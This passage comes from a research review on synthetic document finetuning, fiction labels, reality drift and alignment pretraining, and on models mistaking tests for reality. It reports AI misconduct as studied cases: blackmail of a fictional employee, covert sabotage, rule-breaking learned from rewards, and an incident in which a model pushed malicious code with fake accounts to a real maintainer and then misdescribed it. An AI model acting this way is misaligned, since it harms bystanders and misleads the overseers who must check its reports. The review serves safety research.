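| Documents labeled as fiction | 22% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| No labels, gradient edited to mark fiction | 94% | 76% | 89% | 94% |
| No labels, gradient edited to name a source | 99% | 90% | 93% | 98% |

With labels, the model resisted the claims about 9% of the time on average, no better than without labels. Models handle such labels correctly when the document is in the prompt, so the failure comes from training. Penman suggests that the labels may make up too few of the tokens.

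The missing penalty may matter more. Treating Sheeran's win as fact helps the model predict nearly every sentence of the article. Adding the condition that he won only in documents with a warning doesn't improve those predictions, and nothing in the training data penalizes the model for dropping it. The toy experiment with aliases did include a penalty, because thousands of answers contradicted the unreliable source. Ordinary text about Hogwarts includes one too.

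### Editing the gradient

Penman leaves the documents unlabeled and instead changes what the model learns from them. The model's original weights stay frozen, and finetuning adjusts only a small set of extra weights called an *adapter*. Penman's module consists of small networks attached to the parts of the adapter. As the model trains on a document, these networks receive the model's internal activity, the gradient, and the adapter's current output. They compute a correction, which the training program adds to the gradient before updating the adapter. The module is not used after training, so the result is an ordinary finetuned model.

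The module learns which corrections to make from a teacher, which is the same language model with a set of documents and a notice that they are fictional in its prompt. The teacher answers questions about the documents as if from memory. For example, it might describe a polymer called Crysolene-7, give its supposed strength, and add that no such material exists. A student model trains on the documents through the module, then answers the same questions without the documents or the notice. The difference between the student's answers and the teacher's is used to adjust the module.

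This process used about 4,000 invented subjects, four larger sets of documents, and unrelated questions on which the student was trained to keep answering like the original model. The module then worked on subjects not included in its training, raising resistance to an average of 88% over the four tests. A version that taught the model to attribute the material to a safety test by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, averaged 95%. The paper's headline figure of about 91% seems to combine the two.

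The dentist is a better test than Sheeran because the model already knew things about Sheeran that made an Olympic medal unlikely. It knew nothing about the dentist, so it could have learned that he was invented only from the training. The version that named a source named one in 79% of its resisting answers about the dentist, and never on neutral questions. Scores on two general benchmarks stayed within the margin of error, and the models' knowledge of real facts surrounding the invented subjects barely changed.

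Training one module took about 190 GPU-hours, and each module works for only one combination of language model, adapter settings and kind of label. Penman tested it only on adapters for an 8-billion-parameter model. The label also doesn't work if the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, is lower than the one used to train the module. But the long Sheeran run succeeded at a tenth of that rate, so the total amount of training may matter more than the rate.

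A simpler method, *in-context distillation*, does about as well for a single subject. The model learns the documents and imitates the teacher's answers in the same run, which gave 95% resistance for Sheeran and 100% for the dentist. But this method needs new questions and answers for every subject (about 1,000 questions for the 74 short ones), so the module makes more sense for a developer with many stories.

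It would be harder to teach a model new facts and new fiction together and have it distinguish them later. In the long runs, the other half of the training text was ordinary web pages and conversations, which the model was unlikely to confuse with a claim about a sprinting pop star. Penman also hopes that developers could use the module to train on examples of bad behavior without the model adopting it, but the experiments cover only factual claims. If the refund assistant learned its job through such a module, it might correctly treat its honest customers as fictional, but it might also treat the refund procedure as fictional.

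### Harry Potter becomes half real

The methods so far concern how a model treats the documents it trains on. SDF can also change how it treats fiction it already knew about. To measure this reality drift, Nutter and colleagues ask a model whether something is real or fictional, begin its reply with "It is", and compare the probabilities of the two possible next words:

P(real) = p("real") ÷ (p("real") + p("fictional"))

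The test covers 50 real people, AIs, companies, places and objects, 49 famous fictional ones, and 47 names the researchers made up, such as Orrenhaus Labs. They searched the web for each made-up name to check that nothing matched it. They average the result over seven wordings and several system prompts.

The team then ran SDF on finished assistants. The documents described an AI from an invented company, Nexus Research, with a quirk such as promoting itself or caring unusually strongly about animal welfare. Afterwards, Qwen3-14B gave the Tyrell Corporation, which makes androids in the film *Blade Runner*, a 53% chance of being real, up from 3%. The probability for Harry Potter rose from 1% to 55%. The gap between the average probabilities for real and made-up names shrank from 87 percentage points to 31.

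These figures partly overstate the damage. The formula compares two words and ignores every other reply, but in most of the wordings those two words together typically had less than 5% of the probability. The researchers also let the models answer freely and had another model judge the replies. For Qwen3-14B, this lowered the average for famous fiction from 53% to 30%, but the average for made-up names only from 60% to 58%. The model's acceptance of unfamiliar names is therefore well established, but its doubts about Harry Potter are probably weaker than the first figures suggest.

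A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements gave a different result. Its reading for real things fell from 76% to 60%, while its reading for made-up things rose only from 45% to 50%. This looks more like a general blurring of the line between real and made-up things than a new tendency to accept made-up names as real. It would fit the finding by Minder and colleagues that narrow finetuning shifts a model's internal activity even on the first few tokens of random text. A corpus of novels and newspapers is too varied to shift all of that activity in one direction, which may be another reason why ordinary fiction does less harm.

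The models' preferences also became less stable. Nutter and colleagues asked for choices between pairs drawn from 500 items, fitted a model of the preferences behind the choices, and calculated

decisiveness = average of |2P − 1|

where P is the fitted probability of preferring one item to the other. A firm preference scores close to 1 and a coin toss scores 0. Qwen3-14B fell from 0.65 to 0.33, which means that its average probability of choosing the favored item fell from 83% to 67%. The measure comes partly from *Your model organisms might be fried* (Tan, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), a post about models that finetuning has damaged. One commenter there thought that it might capture something real but found the post's other evidence of damage weak.

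This matters for research as well as for products. Suppose researchers use SDF to make a model lie about one subject, and it then lies about others. They can't tell whether lying spreads naturally or whether the training made the model less able to tell what is true.

### Reading before becoming an assistant

Nutter and colleagues suspect that SDF on a finished assistant disturbs what post-training taught it. To test this, they trained Qwen3-14B's base model on equal amounts of web text and the animal-welfare documents, then turned it into an assistant with 200,000 examples. The resulting model gave a probability of about 95% that Nexus Research and its AI were real. But the average probability it gave for made-up names was only 5 percentage points higher than that of a control model that had not been trained on the documents. When they trained the control model on the documents after it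 had become an assistant, its average reached 61%.

This is good evidence that timing matters, but it was not the only difference. The late reader got the documents without the web text. The early reader also learned the behavior less strongly, scoring 46 out of 100, compared with 66 for the late reader and 29 for the control.

The team's shortcut, *grafting*, avoids repeating post-training. It trains the base model on the documents, records how much each weight changed, and adds the same changes to the finished assistant:

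grafted model = assistant + (base model after reading − base model before reading)

The shortcut assumes that what a model learns from the documents and what it learns in post-training are separate enough to add together, which seems roughly true. After grafting, Qwen3-14B gave the Tyrell Corporation an 18% chance of being real and Harry Potter 25%. It kept a 70-point gap between real and made-up names, and its belief in Nexus Research was as strong as after ordinary SDF. Its decisiveness was 0.45, better than 0.33 but still well below the original.

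The team tested whether grafting does less damage only because it teaches less. For five false claims, they stopped ordinary SDF as soon as its models believed the claims about as strongly as the grafted models did. The gap between real and made-up names was then 60 points with ordinary SDF and 81 with grafting, so weaker belief doesn't explain the benefit.

The grafted changes have to be learned before any assistant training. In OLMo-3-32B, an open model whose developers released versions from every stage, grafting changes learned that early kept nearly all of the original 72-point gap in the final assistant. Using changes learned at any of three later stages shrank the gap by 23 to 30 points. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* describes a cruder sign that training on documents late interferes with assistant training. In 2% to 10% of its replies, the open model gpt-oss-120b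 failed to stop and went on to produce random tokens or text like its training documents.

Grafting also has drawbacks. In Llama 3.3 70B, it made the trained quirk much weaker, with a score of 43 compared with 75 for ordinary SDF and 27 for the untrained model. The effects of training on conversations also transferred poorly. A model finetuned on bad medical advice in the ordinary way was broadly misaligned in 15% of its answers, but the same advice had almost no effect on a grafted model until the researchers tripled the strength of the added changes. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the largest model tested, grafting avoided only 37% of the drift.

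### Single facts do less damage

Sutradhar and Roger ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B with 24 well-known fictional things and 24 invented ones, each paired with a real thing of the same type. For example, they paired the invented Ondari River with the Irrawaddy. They compared 25 models, each trained by ordinary SDF on one false fact, with their single model that accepts facts from a marked section of its prompt.

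| Average chance of being real | Original model | SDF on one fact | Facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known fiction | 0.2% | 6.3% | 0.9% |
| Invented names | 0.8% | 34.3% | 11.6% |

Both kinds of training left the model's confidence in real things intact. Invented names again became more believable to it, but its belief in well-known fiction barely changed, unlike in the experiments with Nexus Research. The two teams used different models and documents, so the reason for this difference isn't certain. Documents about an invented company and its AI may teach a model to accept unfamiliar entities in general more than a false date for a real event does. The five false claims that Nutter and colleagues tested also caused less drift than the quirks did.

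The model that takes facts from its prompt probably did better because its training paired each false document with a visible statement of the fact, so there was less need to change its general beliefs about the world. But its training data also included ordinary answers from the original model and documents about true facts, and these alone could have preserved those beliefs.

### What a tag can do

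Slocum and colleagues use a simpler version of this idea. They put a short tag on each synthetic document, so the model can associate the invented world with a marker that never appears in conversation. Nutter and colleagues found that such a tag at least halved the drift. In Qwen3-14B, the average fell from 52% to 26% for famous fiction and from 59% to 28% for made-up names. Combining the tag with grafting reduced these averages to 16% and 10%.

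The tag also weakened the behavior the documents were meant to teach, by 13 points out of 100 with ordinary SDF and 10 with grafting. Inoculation prompting has a similar trade-off because it ties a lesson to a prompt that users won't see.

The experiments with meaningless tags and explicit warnings measured different things, so their results don't conflict. The tag reduced the spread of belief to unrelated names, but it didn't make models treat the documents as fiction. The models that Slocum and colleagues trained with tags still defended the false claims. Penman's warnings failed to stop belief in the claims, and nobody measured whether they limited drift.

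The same gap exists for the gradient module. It makes a model treat new material as fiction, but Penman didn't test whether the model still knew that the Tyrell Corporation was fictional. Early training and grafting have the opposite limitation, because they protect the model's beliefs about everything else but leave it believing the documents. A developer who wants a model to learn from stories without believing them needs both kinds of protection. The developer might be able to train a base model through the module and graft the result onto the assistant, but the module would first have to learn its corrections on a base model that can't yet answer questions reliably.

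## Do stories about AI change how a real AI behaves?

Even if a model identifies HAL 9000, the computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as fictional, its training data still includes an example of how an AI might act when people try to switch it off. Stories about AI differ from other fiction because a prompt may later put the model in the same role by describing it as an AI whose owners plan to replace it.

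### Self-fulfilling misalignment

In pretraining, a model learns to represent many characters, including AIs. Much of the material about AIs is alarming, such as films about murderous robots, news about chatbots that misbehave, and research papers on why a capable AI might deceive its developers. If a prompt describes the model as an AI, the model may predict that this AI will deceive people. Because a language model acts by writing out its predictions, it would then deceive people itself.

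Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called this *self-fulfilling misalignment* in 2025. A model is *misaligned* when it acts on aims that its developers and users wouldn't endorse. The idea is a special case of persona selection, with "an AI" as the persona. It also suggests an easy remedy: adding training text about AIs that behave well.

The hypothesis is hard to test with existing models because they were all trained on much the same web text. A proper test requires models that differ only in the text about AIs they were trained on.

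### One percent of the corpus

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained such models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. They trained one model on ordinary text and another on text with nearly everything about AI removed, which meant replacing about 9% of the pretraining text. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents about AIs facing high-stakes decisions, which made up about 1% of the total. The AIs chose well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. The documents imitated research papers, news articles, science fiction and film summaries, and included an explanation of why the AI had rejected the alternative.

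The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can give it either the developers' goals or, secretly, the AI's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and 1,503 from a textbook. The synthetic documents covered only the scenarios in the first group, so the textbook questions tested whether the effect spread to other scenarios.

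The table gives the share of misaligned choices. The last column shows the rate after post-training, with a prompt that called the model helpful, honest and harmless.

| What the model read about AIs | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Almost nothing | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Ordinary text and good AIs | 9% | 6% | 9% |
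| Ordinary text and good AIs, added only at the end | 1% | 1% | 9% |
| Ordinary text and bad AIs | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Ordinary text and bad AIs, added only at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% |

Documents about good AIs had a large effect, which extended to the textbook questions and remained after post-training. Scores on seven tests of ability fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points on average. Adding the documents in a final billion tokens of training worked about as well as including them throughout, so developers wouldn't have to train a model from scratch.

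The evidence that bad examples do harm is less consistent. A model that chose at random would score 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% could mean that the model was choosing more randomly, not that it had become more malicious. The model trained on ordinary text also had the strongest tendency to pick an answer by its position. This pulls its score toward 50% and may explain part of the gap between it and the model that read almost nothing about AI.

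After post-training, the model trained throughout on text about bad AIs did better than the one trained only on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier to target in post-training. But when they added the bad examples only at the end, the model chose badly much more often, and after post-training it still did worse than the ordinary model. These results support self-fulfilling misalignment, but the harm seems to depend on when the examples appear in training.

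The experiment has other limits. The team had the resources for only one run of each kind. Post-training used example conversations and pairs of better and worse answers, with no reinforcement learning. The models also only had to choose between two written options. That is much easier than behaving well in a long task, which models of this size can't do.

Surprisingly, actual stories helped far less than the documents about high-stakes decisions. The team tried public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and steadfast AI companion, and nearly 29,000 stories about a virtuous character with a newly invented name. Novels are mostly plot and scenery, and a friendly AI companion in one isn't deciding whether to deceive its developers. The documents about high-stakes decisions also closely resembled the test questions, which may be the main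 reason they worked.

### Anthropic's stories about a good AI

Anthropic's stories had less in common with the tests: they weren't about blackmail or designed to resemble the test scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues had a pretrained model write openly fictional stories about superintelligent AIs that live up to Anthropic's published *constitution*, a document describing how its Claude models should think and behave. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of these stories and then on ordinary chat examples. In staged tests, this model misbehaved significantly less than a model trained without the stories.

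In the best-known of these tests, the model reads a company's emails and learns that an employee named Kyle is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. The model's blackmail rate was 19% after training on a larger collection of stories and documents about the constitution, compared with 65% without that training.

That figure doesn't measure the effect of stories alone. In another comparison, the team added about 12,000 stories to a set of constitution documents, which cut blackmail and other misbehavior by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of these stories described ordinary difficult conversations and narrated the AI's thoughts as it set boundaries or dealt with criticism. The researchers believe this psychological detail matters, but they aren't sure. Any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked just as well.

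The gains lasted through reinforcement learning. The team rewarded four versions of a small Claude model for harmless behavior, three of which had been trained on the constitution documents. All four improved, and the benefit of the documents remained. This was a fairly easy test, because the rewards favored the same conduct as the documents. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

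Two other findings suggest that a model can learn how a good AI behaves without fully applying it to itself. The first comes from a test that gave Claude Sonnet 4 a chance to sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario wasn't called Claude, though it still misbehaved fairly often under its own name. Safety training had apparently changed what the model expected of Claude more than what it expected of AIs in general, so the team also wrote stories about other AIs.

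The second finding is that, after training on the constitution documents, the model answered questions about what Claude thinks differently from questions about what "you" think. Further training on chats with constitution-based answers didn't close this gap, and Claude Opus 4.5, a released model, had it too. A model that answers this way has learned Claude's values partly as facts about someone else. Similarly, Berglund and colleagues' models could learn that Pangolin answers in German without answering in German themselves.

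### OpenAI's attempt

Korbak, Raymond and colleagues found much weaker effects in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026). They took a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, and made three versions. They trained one on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about good AIs (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number about bad AIs, and the third on neither. They then trained all three to reason, using the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and similar problems. They left out safety training so that it would not obscure the effect of the documents.

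On the two-choice questions, the models ranked in the expected order, but the gaps between them were smaller than in the original study. The gaps were even smaller on the textbook questions.

The models then went through seven tests in chat, including one that used real ChatGPT conversations that tended to draw deceptive replies and another that was a version of the blackmail scenario. On five tests, it made little difference whether the model had read about good AIs or bad ones. The version that had read about good AIs did better on blackmail, while the version that had read about bad AIs did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. Both versions scored at least as well on every chat test as the one that had read neither.

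In the last group of tests, the models worked as agents and had opportunities to break rules secretly or to cheat on programming problems that had no honest solution. On average, the three versions didn't differ significantly. The version trained on text about good AIs was the best at not falsifying logs and the worst on a task about checking long documents.

| | Tice and colleagues | Kutasov and colleagues | OpenAI |
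|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | AIs choosing well or badly in high-stakes situations | Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that follow it | Tice and colleagues' documents |
| Amount | About 5.5 billion tokens, or 500 million when added late | Up to about 350 million tokens | About 340 million tokens |
| Later training | Example chats and preferences, some about safety | Example chats, then rewards for harmlessness | Reasoning examples, then rewards for correct answers |
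| Main tests | Two-choice questions | Staged dilemmas | Questions, chats and agent tasks |

### Do the results really conflict?

The results agree more than their headlines suggest. In the blackmail scenario, the closest thing to a shared test, OpenAI's model also did better after reading about good AIs. The results differ mainly on whether the benefit extends to other situations.

OpenAI's comparison also exposes a weakness in Anthropic's. Kutasov and colleagues compared a model trained on their documents with one that wasn't, so some of the improvement could have come from training on any documents about AIs in difficult situations. In OpenAI's experiment, even documents about badly behaved AIs improved the blackmail score. Training a version of Claude on stories about badly behaved AIs would show how much the good behavior in Anthropic's stories contributed.

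The amount of text is unlikely to explain the difference in results, since both companies used up to about 350 million tokens, which worked well at Anthropic but had little effect at OpenAI. More text does help, and the blackmail rate in Anthropic's tests was still falling at the largest amount tried. How closely the documents resembled the tests isn't enough to explain the difference either. OpenAI's documents had less effect as the tests became less like them, but Anthropic's stories were even less like the tests and still worked.

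### Choices and reasons

Anthropic's documents may work better because they explain more. A model trained on a story about an AI clerk who refuses to pay on a forged receipt could learn to refuse forged receipts. If the narrator adds that the clerk is looking after other people's money, the model could apply the same reason to a payroll or a charity's accounts, where there are no receipts.

Kutasov and colleagues have good evidence for this from a related experiment. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI passed up a chance to misbehave reduced misbehavior in similar tests only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the transcripts also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. The team got a similar result with a much smaller set of conversations in which the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. When they left out the step where Claude rewrote the advice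 to fit the constitution better, the rate rose to 19% and most of the benefit disappeared.

But Tice and colleagues' documents included both the AI's choices and its reasons for rejecting the alternative. They differ from Anthropic's mainly because they cover particular dilemmas rather than a whole character. The contrast between choices and reasons is therefore a matter of degree, and nobody has varied the balance between them while keeping the later training the same.

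Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) also found, in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, that reasons made little difference. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to follow a constitution with rules such as avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. One version gave no reasons for the rules, another said to follow them because they were in the constitution, and a third derived them from America's interests. When later training rewarded breaking the rules, the models trained on all three versions came to break them to a similar degree. However, the third version forbade helping with serious harm on the grounds that America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. That is a rather strange reason not to hurt people, and reasons the model already found convincing might have held up better.

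Examples seem to matter as well as explanations. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a charter that AI dispatchers follow in an invented trading world. They then removed the documents that showed dispatchers applying two of the rules and added the same amount of description instead. The models followed those two rules less often. Kutasov and colleagues likewise thought that demonstrations and principles worked best together.

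### What later training leaves open

An invented world from Baines and colleagues helps show when documents affect a model's behavior at all. In it, a dispatcher assigns trading runs to ships' crews, either by following the charter's fairness rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. The team trained models of up to 110 billion parameters on documents about one kind of dispatcher or the other. They then finetuned the models on 8,192 example assignments in which the fair crew was also the cheapest, so the examples taught the task but were consistent with either motive.

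When the two motives later favored different crews, the largest model usually chose the crew that fit its documents. It chose the fair crew 90% of the time after training on documents about the charter, and the cheapest crew 92% of the time after training on documents about profit. The researchers then changed 164 of the examples, or 2%, to favor the other motive. After that, the charter model chose the fair crew 13% of the time, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time. In conversation, the charter model's answers still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as much as before.

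So the documents determined what the examples left open, but a small amount of direct evidence was enough to override 190 million tokens of them. This would explain some of the disagreement. Anthropic's later training was mostly consistent with its documents, as was some of Tice and colleagues'. OpenAI's training had no examples of safe behavior to reinforce what the model had read, and its thousands of mathematics and programming problems could have taught the model unrelated habits.

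Even helpful examples have limits. In another experiment, every example followed the charter, but none depended on two of its seven rules. Reading about the charter raised compliance with those two rules from 19% to 53% in the largest model, but only from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model. The exact figures matter less than the pattern, because the invented world is much simpler than a real job and the team ran most conditions only once.

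### What the rewards favor

Reinforcement learning can weaken the effect of documents even when the rewards don't contradict them. Baines and colleagues trained another model on the ambiguous assignments in two ways. The charter documents raised the rate of fair choices by 34 percentage points with finetuning on example answers, but by only 8 with rewards for correct answers and no written reasoning. In both cases the fair crew was also the cheapest during training, so the difference must have come from the training method. When models could reason first, the documents had a moderate effect, which reinforcement learning reduced slightly. Some models quoted the charter word for word in their reasoning but still chose the cheapest crew.

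This is probably the best available explanation of OpenAI's result, because its models went through a lot of reinforcement learning and reasoned before they acted. But alignment improved during this training on every chat test except blackmail, whatever the models had read, so the rewards didn't simply make the models worse. The training seems to have had a larger effect than the documents, leaving little difference between the three versions.

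Khursheed and colleagues ran a harder test, in which they rewarded models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 training steps, the share of new requests of this kind that the original gpt-oss-20b answered harmfully had risen from 8% to 82%. The models trained on a constitution had reached 60% by then, and after 120 steps they were about as harmful as the original model. Rewarding them for following the constitution on some of the other prompts slowed the increase, but they still reached 65%.

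The constitution did affect how the models reasoned. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the constitution-trained models argued that their rules didn't apply, in one case because a homemade knife was "just a small weapon". After the same rewards, the original model did so before only 34% of its harmful answers. Some good effects also survived. Rewarding harmful answers barely increased lying in the constitution-trained models compared with the original model. After training that rewarded cheating on programming tasks, the constitution-trained models still cheated less on text tasks unlike those in training.

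Jose and Stastny had similarly found that documents presenting cheating as acceptable failed to prevent broader misalignment once a model learned to cheat. Training a model on descriptions of an AI's character apparently gives little protection against rewards that favor a different character.

Rewards can also spread good behavior. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that models rewarded directly for beneficial traits kept their improvements under adversarial pressure. In both this study and Anthropic's, training rewarded the behavior being measured. Whether a disposition survives reinforcement learning may therefore depend more on what the rewards favor than on how the model acquired it.

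### Better behavior or better recognition of tests?

A model may also behave well because it recognizes a test. Tice and colleagues' documents describe many of the situations that safety researchers stage, so reading either set could make those situations easier to recognize. This would explain why both sets seemed to help OpenAI's models in chat. OpenAI's team suggests instead that the documents made alignment failures more noticeable to the model, so it learned good behavior faster from reinforcement learning. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, because the team didn't measure how often the models thought they were being tested.

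Recognizing the tests is a less likely explanation for Anthropic's result. Its stories weren't written to resemble the tests, and the models finished pretraining before the company published the blackmail scenario, so it couldn't have been in their pretraining data. The models could still have suspected a test because the situation was so dramatic. *Alignment pretraining could backfire* warns that models might also recognize the stories as fabricated and come to mistrust their developers.

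Of the possible explanations, the later training has the most direct evidence, followed by the content of the documents. A fairly simple experiment could separate their effects. Researchers could train models on either Anthropic's stories or Tice and colleagues' documents, follow each with each company's later training, and give the four resulting models the same tests. No one seems to have published such an experiment.

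### Later attempts with larger models

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) comes closest to repeating Anthropic's work at another company. McDougall, Conmy and Nanda trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents describing a Gemini with good traits, then on conversations demonstrating those traits. They evaluated the model on four tests unlike its training. In one, it played a therapist while another model, acting as a client, tried to get it to endorse delusions. Training on the conversations improved results on all four tests. Training on the documents improved results on most of them, often adding to the gains from the conversations.

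The documents were much harder to get right. The team spent weeks without a positive result, and its early attempts often damaged the model's abilities. The first successful documents taught the model to list the desired traits, but the model didn't reliably show them in conversation. The researchers think several changes helped, including starting from a model with no post-training and explaining how to weigh one trait against another. They also removed a recurring plot in which a character is annoyed with Gemini and then realizes it was right all along. They didn't test most of these changes separately.

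Documents about AIs can also affect what a model later learns from bad examples. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), O'Brien, Young and colleagues trained a 120-billion-parameter model on about 300 million tokens of documents describing AIs that misbehave only in a special quarantine mode. They then finetuned it to give dangerous medical, financial and sporting advice, with prompts saying that it was in quarantine mode. Outside that mode, it gave bad advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model finetuned with the same prompts but not trained on the documents. Its misalignment on unrelated tests was 17%, compared with 41% for the other model.

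This is good evidence that a model can apply what it has read about AIs to its own later training. But the method didn't work reliably in models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters from the same family, and prompts that merely resembled the training prompts brought back some of the bad behavior. Ordinary inoculation prompting, which needs no documents, worked at least as well.

Geodesic Research, the group behind Tice and colleagues' study, now says that this kind of training is "not a one-size-fits-all solution" once a model goes through the post-training that companies use. The group has moved from training small models from scratch to training large open ones on additional documents, mostly one with 120 billion parameters. It plans to follow the document training with extended reinforcement learning on agent tasks, which its first study left out.

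## What changes when a model takes reality for a test, or a test for reality?

Most of what a language-model agent does before its release is staged. In reinforcement learning it works in artificial offices and computer networks, and safety testers then put it through invented emergencies. Scripts or other models play the people it writes to, and any damage it does affects no one. After release, a task that looks much the same may involve real people, and the model can tell the difference only from the text in front of it.

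Suppose the refund assistant practiced on dummy orders, where a payment moved no money. If it mistakes a real order for a dummy, it may pay out carelessly, because carelessness had no consequences during practice. But if its trainers also graded it for honesty, believing it is being tested could make it more careful than usual. The same mistake can therefore make a model behave worse or better, depending on what it has learned about tests.

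*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is testing it rather than using it for real. This differs from *simulation awareness*, the belief that the people and systems in a task aren't real. The distinction matters because a model has a reason to behave well if it thinks testers are judging its conduct, but has an excuse for harming people it thinks are imaginary.

### Blackmail when the situation seemed real

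In June 2025, Anthropic published a study in which Lynch and co-authors ran the blackmail test involving Kyle and his affair on 16 models from several companies. For Claude Opus 4, the researchers also tried adding an instruction to the prompt to work out whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment before acting.

In 500 runs, the model concluded that it was in an evaluation 64.8% of the time and that the situation was real 21.4% of the time. It reached no conclusion in the rest. It blackmailed Kyle in 6.5% of the runs where it said it was being tested and in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real.

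This is a correlation, because the researchers didn't control which conclusion each run reached. All 500 runs began with the same prompt, so differences in the scenario can't explain the gap. But chance differences early in the model's reasoning could have affected both its conclusion and its conduct. If it happened to start with the ethics of the situation, it might have been more likely to notice how contrived the situation was and less likely to blackmail someone. The researchers also warn that a model's written reasoning may not match what produces its behavior. A proper experiment would assign the belief, perhaps by implanting it with synthetic documents, and compare the blackmail rates.

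Without the notice, Opus 4 blackmailed in 86% of runs when it faced only replacement, and in 96% when its goal also conflicted with the company's. Lynch and co-authors suggest that models may assume a situation is real unless something prompts them to question it. That seems plausible, but 55.1% is well below both figures, so the notice may have made the model more cautious even when it decided the situation was real.

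Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, found no such pattern in a newer scenario. They ran 12 models 20 times each as research agents at a fictional AI lab, working on an experiment the agent had already objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of its 20 runs. In 12 runs it wrote that the scenario might be a test, and it sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8. The two rates would have been equal with one fewer case of sabotage among the 12.

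Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than any other model and, apart from a single run of Kimi K2.6, was the only one to commit covert sabotage. Lynch and colleagues can't rule out that Gemini did both because it recognized the scenario as a test. They chose their main case studies from runs where the model hadn't mentioned a test, but a model can suspect one without saying so.

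### A real developer in an exercise

In July 2026 a model made the opposite mistake and treated real people as part of a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was measuring the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, by having it try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations.

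In the worst run, the model failed to solve the exercise by permitted means and turned to a public software project whose maintainer had no part in the exercise. It submitted a change containing malicious code and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to approve it. An outside developer noticed the problem and posted a warning. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model then called the problem an "honest mistake", pretended to fix it and tried to put the malicious code back. The maintainer never approved the change, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

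In its reasoning, the model referred to the people it was targeting as "personas". Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the institute was still unsure in August how far the model had believed it was in a fictional scenario. The institute and Anthropic published separate investigations in October.

### When the true date looks false

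For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked several models whether the maintainer was a real person. Mythos 5 often said no, giving the date as one reason. In one answer it called the whole environment synthetic and cited "future-dated timestamps (2026)". The year was in fact 2026, and Anthropic had released the model that June.

Every language model is liable to this error because its training data ends before anyone uses the model, so the true date is later than almost every date in that data. This usually causes a small mistake, as when Sutradhar and Roger's model assumed it was 2023 and got a company's age wrong, but Mythos 5 saw the correct date and took it as evidence that the situation was fake.

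A clue should change a model's mind about whether it is in a simulation only if the clue is more likely in a simulation than in reality, or the reverse. In 2026, real systems will almost certainly show the year 2026, and so will a good simulation of the present, which means the year doesn't help a model tell them apart. Mythos 5 reasoned as if the real world had stopped when its training data did, which would make a real timestamp from 2026 almost impossible. After that mistake, further evidence only makes the error worse. In another answer, the model noticed that GitHub and other sources all agreed on the year and took their agreement as a sign of a high-quality forgery. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that a lack of inconsistencies is evidence against a simulation.

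In 83% of its answers, the model cited the mention of AI coding tools in the maintainer's profile, though many real programmers use such tools. Of the 15 kinds of invalid argument the researchers compiled, the one about the year appeared in only about 12% of answers, and the one about agreement between sources appeared in about 1%. Nothing suggests that the model would have behaved differently if its training data had run to the summer of 2026.

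### Telling the model that the target is real

The institute also replayed the incident to see what would make Mythos 5 stop. On long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its progress and continues from it. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before the model submitted its malicious change, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator supplied the responses so nobody could be harmed.

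The statements made no difference to the attack rate. Even with all 16 in the summary, Mythos 5 continued in all 25 runs, counting preparation for an attack as well as attempts. But when the researchers stopped the task and asked the model about the attack, about four statements were enough to make it say, more often than not, that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the exercise.

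The researchers then added a section that explicitly told the model not to attack, and the number of runs with attacks fell from 25 to 3.

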